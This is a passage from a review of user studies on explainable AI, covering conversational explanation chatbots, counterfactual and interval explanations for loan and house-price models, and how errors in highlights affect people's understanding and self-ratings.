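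In the third part, people asked a chatbot questions, and it picked the right type of explanation for each one. They got the information they wanted, but the chatbot didn't tell them why the explanation they had started with couldn't have provided it. One person read about local importance and still thought that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. Another asked why ICE curves couldn't rank the features and preferred to keep using them. A third found it very confusing that the global and local charts ranked the features differently. The paper gives examples but no counts, and everybody used the dashboard before the chatbot, so the interviews can't show which works better.

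In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) compared a dashboard with a chatbot. They asked five people with healthcare backgrounds which feature had contributed most to the prediction for one heart patient. The dashboard showed local and global importance in neighbouring panels, and all five named the top global feature instead of the top local one. With the chatbot and a different patient, four of the five correctly named the top local feature. But the chatbot also confused one participant, who named the language model running the chat when asked to describe the model that made the predictions. With only five participants, the study shows that these mistakes happen but not how often.

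A much larger experiment was less favourable to chatbots. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some had no explanations, some had a dashboard with five types of explanation, some had one of two chatbots with set questions, and the rest could type anything to a chatbot built on GPT-4. According to the abstract, chatbots can improve understanding more than a dashboard, but in the main test participants' ratings of their understanding did not differ significantly. On the one objective measure of understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups that had explanations, although it spent the most time on the study.

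That measure compared the features that people called most important to their own decision with the model's SHAP ranking, so a person who understood the model but disagreed with it would score badly. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group in a follow-up that they had not preregistered. A second result doesn't depend on that ranking. When a person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, people without explanations kept their answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% for those using the dashboard and 11% for those using the GPT-4 chatbot.

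Talking with an expert can teach people to read an explanation. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) had 120 people choose the best of three image classifiers. All three gave the same labels to the test images, so the only clue was which parts of each image were highlighted. Half of the participants then chatted with a human expert they believed was an AI system, while the other half reread the material for 15 minutes. The chat raised the share of right choices from 38% to 53% for a highlighting method called LIME, and from 82% to 92% for another called Grad-CAM. Rereading made little difference. Many of the questions in the chats were about the basics of machine learning, the kind of background that readers need but an explanation can leave out. Before the chat, these participants rated their understanding of the two methods almost the same, at 4.0 and 4.2 out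 of 7, even though they did more than twice as well with Grad-CAM.

It is less clear that a language model can take the expert's place. In a pilot by Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, 42 people studied charts of a model that predicts bike rentals. Some could ask a language model for help, and the others had a fixed set of written questions and answers. Both groups then took a test about the model without this help. The chatbot group got 50% right and the other group 47%. Kruschel and colleagues wouldn't expect a larger sample to change this much, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly range from about 9 points in favour of the written answers to 15 in favour of the chatbot.

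A better chatbot can also help. *SimXAI* (2026) improved the conversational part of TalkToModel, an earlier explanation chatbot, and in 30 sessions people answered more questions about explanations correctly. But the interviews showed that a person can get better at finding answers and still misread the first chart.

### Correcting the first reading before giving the answer

Teachers know this problem well. Students who hold a misconception often keep it after reading a correct account of the subject. Texts that state the misconception, explain why it is wrong and then give the right answer can work better, and psychologists call these refutation texts. Xuan and colleagues built the Explanation Navigator on the same pattern. A person looks at one explanation and types questions about it, and the system takes up to four steps:

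1. It works out what the person wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide this.
3. If not, it explains why. To somebody who wants to rank features by their ICE curves, it explains that each curve varies one feature and keeps the others fixed, so the curves show how the score would respond to a change but not how much each feature contributed to the current score.
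4. It shows a different explanation that does contain the answer, and explains why this one suits the question.

If the explanation on the screen is enough, the system answers from it and skips the last two steps. The researchers call step 3 scope disclosure.

The researchers wrote a short description of what each type of explanation is for, how it works and what it can't show, so the system doesn't rely on its language model, GPT-5.1, for the limits of each chart. The descriptions include misreadings the researchers had heard in the interviews. Ordinary code produces the charts. In a sample of 100 questions from the later experiment, the system picked a suitable tool 83% of the time, so users sometimes got the wrong chart.

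The system gives only the warning relevant to the question, because readers would struggle to find it in a full list. Günther and colleagues prefer to state the limits from the start. On one of their explanation cards, a refused loan applicant reads that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would have been enough, and that more would also be enough, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The applicant also reads that changing jobs or having a different number of dependants could alter the decision.

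A card reaches people who would never ask a chatbot. Someone who is sure that a steep curve means an important feature, for example, has no reason to ask about it. But the person writing the card has to guess which misreadings to prevent, whereas a chatbot can respond to each reader's question. Günther and colleagues support their cards with mathematical arguments, and testing both approaches on the same readers would show which advantage matters more.

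In two experiments with 364 people in total, Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, found that counterfactuals about an AI's predictions made people more likely to believe that the features cause the outcome in the real world. A general warning that AI systems pick up correlations, which need not be causes, weakened this effect.

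### The experiment with 316 people

To test the Explanation Navigator, Xuan and colleagues gave each of 316 people either local importance charts or ICE curves, again about credit scores. In each half, a third had only the explanation and a brief note on what it shows. Another third had a chatbot that stopped after step 3, so it warned them but didn't show a second explanation. The rest had the full system.

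People with a chatbot practised on two sample applicants and had to ask it at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, with no chatbot available. Four of the questions could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option for every question.

| Questions answered correctly | Explanation only | With warnings | Full system |
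|---|---|---|---|
| Local importance, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Local importance, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

On answerable questions about ICE curves, people with the full system scored 13.4 percentage points higher than people with only the explanation, and about the same as those with warnings.

Without a chatbot, people were as bad at noticing what was missing as in Xuan and colleagues' earlier study of 200 people. The unanswerable questions about local importance had three or four options, so a score of 28.7% is about what random guessing would give. The warnings made a large difference, and the second explanation added 16 points for local importance and 26 for ICE curves. These further gains partly support the doubts Xuan and colleagues expressed in 2025 about relying on warnings alone. Even with the full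 system, people got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

Two of the paper's overall scores, both for local importance, don't match the table's separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. Weighting those scores by the four answerable and six unanswerable questions gives 44.3% for the explanation alone and 71.6% for the full system, but the paper reports 49.3% and 76.0%. The gain from the full system is about 27 points either way.

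People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how well they understood them. For local importance, people who had received warnings understood the chart better on both kinds of question than people who had only the chart, but rated it as less "sufficiently detailed". A designer who relied on this rating would have removed the warnings. The rating was higher again with the full system. Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly between the groups.

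The drop in the rating fits the idea, from the 200-person study, that people answer "cannot tell" more readily when they feel an explanation leaves something out. But people with the full system felt this less and were even better at recognising limits, so there must be other ways to learn to recognise them.

### What people learned from the chatbot

With the full system, scores on answerable questions rose by about 13 points for both types of explanation. They would have fallen if the chatbots had taught people to answer "cannot tell" indiscriminately, so people had learned to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

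They may have done so by rote. The quiz used the same five kinds of question for both applicants. Four of these came from the interviews, and the researchers had written the typical mistakes from those interviews into the system. A person could learn, without understanding why, that the importance chart never shows the answer to a question about changes. That rule is correct and useful, but it wouldn't help with a new kind of question, such as whether two features interact.

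People who used a chatbot may also have learned how strict the quiz was. One question about the ICE curves was whether a higher on-time payment rate would raise other applicants' scores. As with BMI and disease in the 200-person study, most people would say yes from general knowledge, but the strict answer is "cannot tell" because the curves describe only one applicant. The chatbots taught people to answer this strictly, while some people without a chatbot may have understood the curves but answered from common sense.

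The instructions also differed. Everyone knew that the quiz would test whether the chart gave enough information, but only the chatbot users read that their goal was to identify what it "can or cannot provide". They also saw sample questions similar to those in the quiz, and they spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. These differences could have widened the gap between people with and without a chatbot. They can't explain the difference between the two chatbot groups, which had the same instructions and took about the same time, so the evidence for adding a second explanation is stronger than the evidence for the warning.

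It is still unclear whether the second explanation needs the warning. A fourth group, whose chatbot went straight to the right explanation, would have settled this, but the experiment did not include one because this approach had not worked reliably in the interviews. However, the people interviewed had already defended their readings aloud and seen a dashboard before they used that chatbot. People who use it without doing either first might learn more.

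The benefit of the second explanation also has more than one possible cause. Xuan and colleagues suggest that it provides a contrast, because someone who has seen a real ranking of features can more easily see that an ICE curve isn't one. That would fit the larger gain for ICE curves. But in step 4 the system also explains why the new chart suits the question. This explanation restates much of the warning, and the repetition alone may have helped.

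The experiment does not show whether people would ask questions without being required to. Participants had to ask at least ten and asked only 11 or 12 on average, and they could click on suggested questions instead of thinking of their own. By the researchers' rough count, 77.5% of the questions went beyond what the explanation could show, which suggests that the system would have plenty to correct if people did ask.

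The experiment also didn't test whether the lesson lasts, since the quiz came right after the practice. Research on refutation texts has mixed results. In *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, such texts weakened false beliefs only briefly and didn't change which teaching practices people intended to use. In *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students' and Teachers' Later Reasoning*, corrections of myths about the brain and learning still helped after a month, and helped more if they came with an explanation. In a separate experiment with a test after one week, the explanation made no difference.

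A review, *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, describes an experiment by Lithander and colleagues in which the sentence "This statement is false" worked as well as a correction with reasons, even a month later. If that holds for charts, the Explanation Navigator could replace its account of how ICE curves work with one sentence saying that they don't show importance.

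## Counterfactual statements: ratings and test scores

Counterfactuals are short and suggest a course of action. Wachter and colleagues hoped they would help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time, and wanted institutions to provide them after both favourable and unfavourable decisions. Later experiments give more evidence that counterfactuals help people get a better result next time than that they help people understand the decision. The experiments also suggest that a counterfactual is more useful when it gives a range of values instead of a single one.

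### What a range adds

A point counterfactual gives one new value for each feature that has to change. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, and the decision changes for every combination of values inside the ranges. For the loan applicant, who has an income of 2 and debts of 5, an interval counterfactual might be that the bank would have lent with an income between 2.2 and 3 and debts between 4 and 5. Even the worst combination, an income of 2.2 and debts of 5, scores 1.54 − 1.5 = 0.04, which is just enough to get the loan.

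The table shows what a careful reader could conclude about four new applications.

| New application | Bank's decision | Known from "an income of 2.2"? | Known from the ranges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 3, debts 5 | Loan | Not strictly | Yes |
| Income 2.5, debts 4.5 | Loan | No | Yes |
| Income 2.2, debts 6 | Refusal | No | No |
| Income 3, debts 6 | Loan | No | No |

From the ranges, the applicant can work out two cases that the single value leaves open, and can see that debts matter too. But the outcome is guaranteed only inside the ranges. The last two applications both fall outside, and the bank refuses one and accepts the other. A reader who assumes that the ends of a range are the model's real limits will be wrong about the last application.

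### Estimating house prices with an AI

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of counterfactual on 236 people recruited online. They estimated house prices with help from a model that used ten features, such as living area and year of construction. Each person saw either point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, feature importance scores or no explanation. Because the model predicted a price rather than a yes/no decision, the counterfactuals described changes that would have lowered that price by 50,000. Each range in the interval counterfactuals covered a tenth of the feature's full span.

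In the first part, people saw 20 houses with the model's price and the explanation, and estimated the true price. Röber and colleagues treated a smaller error as a sign of better understanding. Compared with no explanation, all three types of explanation reduced the error slightly: intervals by 0.164 standard deviations (p < 0.05), points by 0.123 (p = 0.079) and importance scores by 0.097 (p = 0.163). Only the effect of intervals is statistically significant.

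The abstract describes intervals as clearly superior to the other explanations, which goes too far. Intervals beat points by only 0.041, while the p-values imply a margin of error of roughly 0.14 on each effect. Röber and colleagues themselves found no significant differences between the types of explanation. Intervals and points fell on opposite sides of the significance threshold, but that doesn't mean intervals work better.

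It is also doubtful that this part measured understanding. The screen showed the model's fairly accurate price, so participants could do well by copying it. The last part of the experiment gives some reason to suspect that some did. For each of 30 houses, people chose whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate, and those who had seen intervals chose the model significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation. This difference disappeared when three of the ten features were hidden. Comparing people's first estimates with the model's price would help show how much of the gain came from copying.

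The middle part was a forward simulation test. People saw 20 new houses without the model's price or an explanation, and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. After each answer they saw the model's price and its explanation, so they could learn as they went. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate. Intervals may have helped people use a prediction they could see, but there is no sign that intervals taught people to reproduce the model's predictions.

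### Ranges in a loan test

An earlier study that compared points and ranges directly found a much larger difference. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed 252 Americans explanations of refused loans. For one applicant, the point version gave an income of $854 and the range version gave $412 to $1,013. Participants answered 12 questions of three types: which change would be most likely to win approval, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature of an approved application would be most likely to cause a refusal if it changed slightly.

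People given ranges got 9.24 questions right on average, compared with 5.46 for people given single values. They also rated their understanding higher, at 18.33 out of 25 compared with 13.49. Across all participants, higher ratings went with higher scores, though the difference between the two groups accounts for part of that link.

Much of the gap in scores probably comes from how much information people had, not from how easily they could read it. Suppose a new applicant earns $600 and meets all the other conditions. Somebody with the range can see that this is enough, but somebody with the single value has to guess whether $600 is close enough to $854, and the test had no "can't tell" option. In their comments, 45 of the 125 people with single values described judging by closeness, which is unreliable because a similar application can still fail. Of the 127 people with ranges, 59 described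 checking whether the values fell inside them.

The result is easier to reconcile with the house-price experiment because VanNostrand and colleagues' participants could see an explanation when they predicted a decision, while Röber and colleagues' participants had to predict from what they had learned earlier.

VanNostrand and colleagues also presented the same information as a table, as sentences or on number lines. The format did not significantly affect understanding, but people took about 8 minutes to answer the questions when given sentences and about 6 when given number lines.

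### A points table, Shapley values and counterfactuals

Three years earlier, John-Mathews had compared ratings with test scores for three types of explanation in the experiment with 400 French adults. One group saw a transparent model, which was a table of the points the bank awarded for each feature. The applicant had 201 points and needed more than 210. Another group saw a chart of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features and are the basis of SHAP. A third group read two counterfactuals, and a fourth got no explanation.

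| Measure | No explanation | Points table | Shapley chart | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand the algorithm" (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Understandability test (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| "I can change my request to get the loan" (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Actionability test (0–2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| "I can predict other decisions" (1–7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
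| Generalisability test (0–2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

**Understandability.** People felt they understood the points table better than the Shapley chart, but they did better on the test with the chart. In the test, people had to say whether the applicant's instalment rate and years of employment had worked for or against the application. The chart showed the answers directly with green and red bars. The table showed that the instalment rate had earned 36 points, which readers had to compare with the 36 to 39 points that other rates earned. The test therefore favoured the chart. People who said they understood the algorithm from the table may still have been right, since the table contained the whole rule. The difference in test scores (1.36 with the table, 1.52 with the chart) could also be due to chance. Its p-value, calculated from the published statistics, is about 0.11, compared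 with about 0.04 for the difference in ratings.

**Actionability.** The Shapley chart raised the rating but hardly changed the test score. The counterfactuals and the points table got almost the same rating, but people scored higher with the table. This is surprising because the counterfactuals covered both right answers, €3,500 and 8 months. According to them, the bank would have lent if the amount had been between €3,000 and €4,000, or if the term had been under 12 months. Yet people who used them averaged barely one right answer out of two.

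Perhaps they did not believe that asking for more money could help. The average was near 1, as we would expect if most people accepted the shorter term and rejected the larger loan, but John-Mathews doesn't report the two questions separately. In VanNostrand and colleagues' study, 69 of the 252 participants were puzzled about why the model required particular values, and some called changes such as a larger loan illogical. People may accept an odd rule more easily when they can see it in a complete table of points.

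**Generalisability.** People shown counterfactuals felt more able to predict other decisions than people shown no explanation, but their predictions were less accurate. The test asked about owning life insurance instead of a car and about having more past loans approved. The counterfactuals covered neither of these changes, though the points table did. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention away from the features they left out.

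The scores can also be read more favourably, because "I don't know" was a possible answer and only right answers counted. A reader who noticed that the counterfactuals did not mention life insurance might sensibly have chosen "I don't know" and scored nothing. The higher ratings make this unlikely to be the full explanation. Neither result is very firm, however, because both have p-values of 0.02 and the study made 18 such comparisons with the group that had no explanation.

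Both counterfactuals in this experiment gave ranges, so ranges alone do not make people good at predicting how a model treats other features.

### Liking a counterfactual and finding it easy

How much people like counterfactuals depends on whether the decision was in their favor. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) had 216 people choose between pairs of explanations for online advertisements and refused loans. Another 960 did the same for loans that a bank had granted or refused.

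From these choices, Ramon and colleagues estimated a preference score for each format. If two explanations differ only in format and their formats score a and b, a person with average preferences chooses the first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

For advertisements, counterfactuals scored −0.437 and a list of the features that favoured the decision scored 0.765, so the average person would choose the list over counterfactuals about 77% of the time. After the bank granted a mortgage, counterfactuals scored −0.996 and a list of features for and against scored 0.600, so the average person would choose the list about 83% of the time. After the bank refused a mortgage, all the formats scored close to zero, so people no longer disliked counterfactuals but did not prefer them to the other formats either.

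This makes sense because a counterfactual tells a refused applicant how to get the loan, but tells an approved one how they could have failed to get it, which few people want to know. That information may still help someone check how close they came to a refusal, so the result doesn't refute Wachter and colleagues' proposal to explain favourable decisions this way. The study also casts some doubt on the appeal of short explanations, since people preferred explanations with six features to those with three in every setting except refusals of small loans.

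But the participants were choosing on behalf of fictional people, and they never had to use the explanations. Ramon and colleagues did not measure understanding.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, measured both ratings and performance, but their 288 participants took the bank's position instead of the applicant's. Each decided on eight loan requests with no help, with an AI's prediction, or with the prediction and one of four types of explanation. People with counterfactuals found their explanation harder to understand than people with a Shapley chart did (p = 0.015). The counterfactuals also seem to have made the rest of the screen feel harder, since this group rated the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy as harder to understand than people who saw the same information without an explanation did (p = 0.039).

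That may be because each explanation was long, a table of three alternative applications with up to 11 features each. Despite the low ratings, counterfactuals raised the odds of a correct decision by almost half. This improvement is only suggestive, because the p-value of 0.015 was above the 0.01 threshold that Cau and Spano had set. A decision counted as correct if it matched the real outcome in the data, so a person could make a correct decision without understanding the AI.

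### Three different questions

Many of these results seem to conflict because the tests cover different things a person might want to know, such as how the model behaves in general, why it made a particular decision, or what to do next.

Counterfactuals have a mixed record of helping people understand how a model behaves in general. They did not help people predict a model's house price estimates, and they may have made John-Mathews's participants worse at predicting other loan decisions. However, *Features of Explainability* (2022) tested 127 people on a model that predicted whether somebody was over the alcohol limit for driving. Counterfactuals improved people's predictions there compared with no explanation, but not compared with statements of cause, according to Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. This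 conflicts with the house price and loan results, though the task was easier. The model used only five features, including body weight and units of alcohol, and most people have some idea of how these matter.

A counterfactual is a poor guide to why a decision happened, and readers often mistake the features it names for the most important ones. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that the trend towards explanations people can act on has ethical downsides. A bank that mentions only income, because income seems easier to change, gives usable advice but hides the role of debts.

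Counterfactuals do best at helping people see what to do next. They raised the score on John-Mathews's actionability test from 0.49 to 1.05. Still, participants in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) rated explicit instructions as more actionable than counterfactuals. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that common measures of how small a change is match people's preferences poorly, although developers often look for the smallest change that would work. Sometimes the person can't change anything. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a small study of smart homes, the counterfactual for such a case differed from a statement of cause only in its wording.

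Even a correct and achievable counterfactual can be bad advice if the model lacks information about the person's circumstances. Upadhyay and colleagues tested this with 100 people who played career counsellors. An employer had turned down students for internships, and the counsellors chose courses to improve the students' skills before they reapplied. The employer's feedback was either a counterfactual, which gave skill levels that would have been enough, or a ranked list of the three most important skills. The students were short of money and needed to reapply quickly, but the feedback was not based on when the courses ran.

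Students succeeded about equally often with counterfactuals (78.5%) and with the list (77.2%). When the timetable suited the counterfactual, successful plans took an average of 2.00 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.08 with the list. When it didn't, they took 2.90 and 2.47, although a two-semester plan was always available. Most people followed the counterfactual closely, while people with the list more often looked for a faster route. The refused loan applicant could lose time in the same way by working towards a higher income when paying off some debts would be quicker.

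In a later experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues offered two counterfactuals instead of one. People now succeeded more often than with the list, but their plans were still slower than with the list when the timetable didn't fit. People liked the list least in every experiment.

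## Highlighted data with known errors in the highlights

Real highlights can misrepresent a model, unlike the disease-risk charts, which were accurate even when people misread them. The methods that produce highlights only estimate which parts of the data a model relied on, and users can't check the estimate. Baer and colleagues therefore gave 200 people highlights with a known amount of error. People predicted an AI's decisions much less accurately with highlights that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones, and how well they thought they understood the AI was only weakly related to how well they predicted its decisions. Even with fully correct highlights, fewer than half of the participants learned to predict the decisions well.

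### A peak hidden in a random curve

Participants saw a curve on unlabelled axes and predicted whether an AI would put it in Class A or Class B. Each curve had 200 points and started as a random walk, a line that moves up or down by a small random amount at every point. Baer and colleagues then added a peak or a valley, 30 points long, at a random place. An added peak put the curve in Class A, and an added valley put it in Class B. The random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to find by eye.

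Coloured highlighting marked the part of the curve that had supposedly decided the class. The bump's position was unrelated to the class, so people couldn't tell the class from the highlight alone and had to learn what to look for within it.

Baer and colleagues placed the highlight exactly over the bump for one group. For the other three, they shifted it left or right at random, so that it overlapped the bump by 85%, 70% or 55%. At 70%, the highlight was 9 points off, so it covered 21 of the bump's 30 points and 9 points of meaningless random walk. The highlights looked equally convincing in every group, and each person saw only one level of error.

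People first made 20 training predictions and saw the AI's decision after each one. They then made 20 test predictions without feedback (a form of forward simulation), and only these counted toward their accuracy scores. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

A curve's class depended only on which bump the researchers had added, and no real AI was involved. Nobody knows exactly which points a real model uses, so a researcher can't make a highlight for it that is 70% correct. With a real model, poor predictions might also be due to the model's errors or to a bad measure of correctness. Baer and colleagues chose abstract curves because people can often recognise what is in a photograph even when the highlight is in the wrong place.

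### How well people predicted the decisions

The table shows the average accuracy on the test and what people wrote when asked which pattern the AI used.

| Overlap with the bump | People | Mean accuracy | Named the peaks or valleys | Named something else | Named no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 | 37 | 9 |
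| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 | 33 | 13 |

The 51 people who saw fully correct highlights averaged 0.690, but their scores varied widely. Twenty-three got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. So the errors mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI at all. During training, only the group with fully correct highlights rose clearly above chance, which it did by the seventh curve.

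The shape of the bump may help explain why the errors were so harmful. A highlight over the left half of a peak shows a rise, and so does one over the right half of a valley. At 55% overlap, someone looking only at the highlight would often have seen a slope that could belong to either class. This can't be the full explanation, because at 70% overlap the top of a symmetrical peak would still be inside the highlight, 6 points from its edge.

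Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons between groups. For each, they tested whether accuracy was lower with the worse highlights, and whether they could rule out a drop of 10 percentage points (two more errors in 20 predictions).

| Overlap compared | Drop in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 85% | 6.6 | −1.7 to 14.8 | Inconclusive |
| 100% and 70% | 14.6 | 7.0 to 22.2 | Meaningful drop |
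| 100% and 55% | 16.5 | 9.0 to 24.0 | Meaningful drop |
| 85% and 70% | 8.1 | 1.9 to 14.2 | Meaningful drop |
| 70% and 55% | 1.9 | −3.2 to 7.0 | No meaningful difference |

The result is inconclusive about whether small errors in the highlights matter. Going from 100% to 85% could cause anywhere from zero to three extra errors in 20. This uncertainty is unfortunate for developers, because Baer and colleagues think real highlighting methods could plausibly differ by about this much.

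Baer and colleagues interpret the results as showing a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which highlights are no longer useful and further errors make little difference. But the data fit a steady decline about as well. Accuracy fell by 6.6 and 8.1 points over the first two steps, which left the 70% group only 4.4 points above chance. Even a further fall to pure guessing would have been well short of the 10-point drop that the researchers were trying to rule out. For people who already know the rule, highlights with 55% overlap might still be much worse than highlights with 70%.

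The experiment also had no group without highlights, so its results don't show whether the highlights with 55% overlap were merely useless or drew people's attention away from a bump that some would otherwise have found.

### Good predictions with the wrong rule

People who could name the rule usually predicted well, at least when the highlights were fully correct. In the group that saw fully correct highlights, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule got at least 16 predictions right. But of the 23 people in that group who got at least 16 right, 9 named a different pattern and 2 named none.

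Some of them may have learned to link the highlighted shapes with the classes without being able to describe the link, as Baer and colleagues suggest. A slightly wrong rule can also work well. For example, someone who thinks the AI checks whether the highlighted part is higher than its surroundings will get many peaks and valleys right. Which rule a person has in mind hardly matters for a new curve of the same kind, but it could matter a great deal when the data change or the person has to explain the AI to someone else.

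With 85% overlap, more people named the rule (17), but only 8 of them got at least 16 predictions right. The coding of short answers was imprecise, and a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. A slightly misplaced highlight may also still let people discover the rule but make it harder to apply to a particular curve. The numbers are too small to tell.

Across the four groups, 23 people described only the colours and never mentioned the curve. One wrote that the AI "focused on the hot areas". Better highlights would not have helped them much, because they had not understood that the colours marked parts of the data.

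### When ratings track understanding

After the test, people rated their agreement with five statements about the explanations, including that they understood how the AI worked and that the explanations were helpful, detailed and complete. Most people gave all five statements similar ratings (correlations of 0.65 to 0.83), but the ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.24 at most).

The results change when the groups are analyzed separately. Among people shown fully correct highlights, those who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43. In the other three groups, most correlations were close to zero. The exceptions were the correlations for helpfulness ratings in the groups with 85% and 55% overlap (0.25 and 0.22), which Baer and colleagues think were probably due to chance.

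Even with fully correct highlights, the link held mainly among people who had learned to predict the AI. Among the 23 who got at least 16 predictions right, the correlations were 0.21 to 0.33. Among the other 28, they were between −0.15 and 0.10, so the ratings did not distinguish those who had understood a little from those who had understood nothing.

In the two groups with the worst highlights, this result is less informative than it looks. Guessing on 20 questions would by itself produce a standard deviation in accuracy of about 0.11, and the actual standard deviations were 0.131 and 0.125. Most of the differences in accuracy were therefore luck, which no rating could have tracked. The group with 85% overlap provides better evidence because its accuracy varied much more (a standard deviation of 0.179), and most of its ratings still didn't track accuracy. However, a correlation based on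 51 people has a margin of error of almost 0.3, and these analyses were exploratory, so a larger study is needed to confirm the claim that ratings track understanding only when highlights are fully correct.

This finding, if it holds up, is a problem for anyone who relies on ratings. Developers usually collect ratings because they don't know how good an explanation is, but they would need to know the highlights are correct before they could trust the ratings. Even correct explanations don't guarantee useful ratings, as the Shapley chart in John-Mathews's loan experiment showed.

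Average ratings fell as the highlights got worse, but far less than they should have. With fully correct highlights, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%. About 18 of the 48 people with the worst highlights said they understood the AI, although only 2 of them could name the rule. A developer who compared ratings for the best and worst highlights would probably choose the right ones, but one who tested only the worst would find that more than a third of users felt they understood, and might well be satisfied.

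### Helpful highlights for wrong answers

People may rate highlights as helpful just because the highlights match what they would have marked themselves. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared highlights made by people with highlights made by machines. In the first part of the study, 40 people answered questions about short texts and explained their answers in writing or by highlighting the words that supported them. The machine highlights came from two methods that estimate which words BERT, a language model, had relied on. Few of the words people highlighted also scored highly with these methods.

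Another 136 people then judged whether answers to such questions were correct. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with one type of explanation or none. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI, even when people had written them.

People rated the human highlights as clearly more helpful than the machine ones, by 1.2 points out of 5 for the machine method integrated gradients. But the human highlights contained no information about any AI, because the answers they supported also came from people. Highlighting only the answer in the text seemed about as helpful.

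The more popular highlights did not lead to better judgements. People judged 81% of the answers correctly with integrated gradients, the least popular type, 72% with human highlights, and 79% with no highlights. These differences could easily be due to chance, since each group had only about 15 people. The wrong answers could also differ between groups, because people and BERT made different mistakes.

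Participants who found the explanations more helpful did somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI more (−0.38). Pafla and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer. Participants correctly judged 95% of the right answers but only 52% of the wrong ones.

The harm from trusting an AI depends on how often it is wrong. Somebody who accepted every answer would have scored 50% in this study, but would score 90% with an AI that was right nine times out of ten. The correlations also can't show that the highlights caused the errors. People who read the text carefully may have caught more wrong answers and therefore found the explanations less helpful.

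Other studies give the concern more weight. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of highlights on images and found several in which the highlights made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. In one, they led medical experts to see disease in normal images. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without explanations, 55% found some benefit, 30% found some harm and 70% found no effect on at least one measure. (A single study could find all three.)

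Whether highlights helped depended largely on the task. They were most useful for finding faults in an AI, such as reliance on something irrelevant in the image. They rarely helped people classify images, a task closer to what Pafla and colleagues' participants did when they checked answers against a text.

### Seeing, reading and interpreting a highlight

A person can fail to learn from a highlight in several ways. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, proposed a model called CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations), which divides understanding into three stages and names a property of the explanation that supports each one:

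- *Legibility* is how easily people can see the parts of an explanation. Pale yellow highlighting on a white background has poor legibility.
- *Readability* is how easily people can take in what it states. A decision tree with more than 20 nested branches may be perfectly visible but hard to follow.
- *Interpretability* is how well it helps people work out why the model produced its output.

A person with poor eyesight might not see which part of Baer and colleagues' curves is highlighted. Another might see it but not realise that the colours mark the points that mattered for the AI's classification, which may be what happened to the 23 people who described only the colours. A third might look at the right part of the curve and still not work out that peaks and valleys determine the class. Sharper colours would help only the first person, and a better legend might help the second. The third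 may need a different kind of explanation.

The model is less helpful for deciding which explanations are interpretable. Labarta and colleagues' example of a good one is a counterfactual, a type of explanation that readers often misinterpret. It says that the bank refused a loan because the applicant's income was $5,000 too low, and that $50,000 would be enough.

To test the model, Labarta and colleagues showed 455 people images with highlights in three colour schemes, including Cividis, which was designed for people with colour blindness, and asked whether the AI had classified each image correctly. People were right 51.4% of the time on average, barely better than guessing, but their average confidence was 73%. The published rates imply that they favoured one of the two answers, giving it about two-thirds of the time whether or not it was right.

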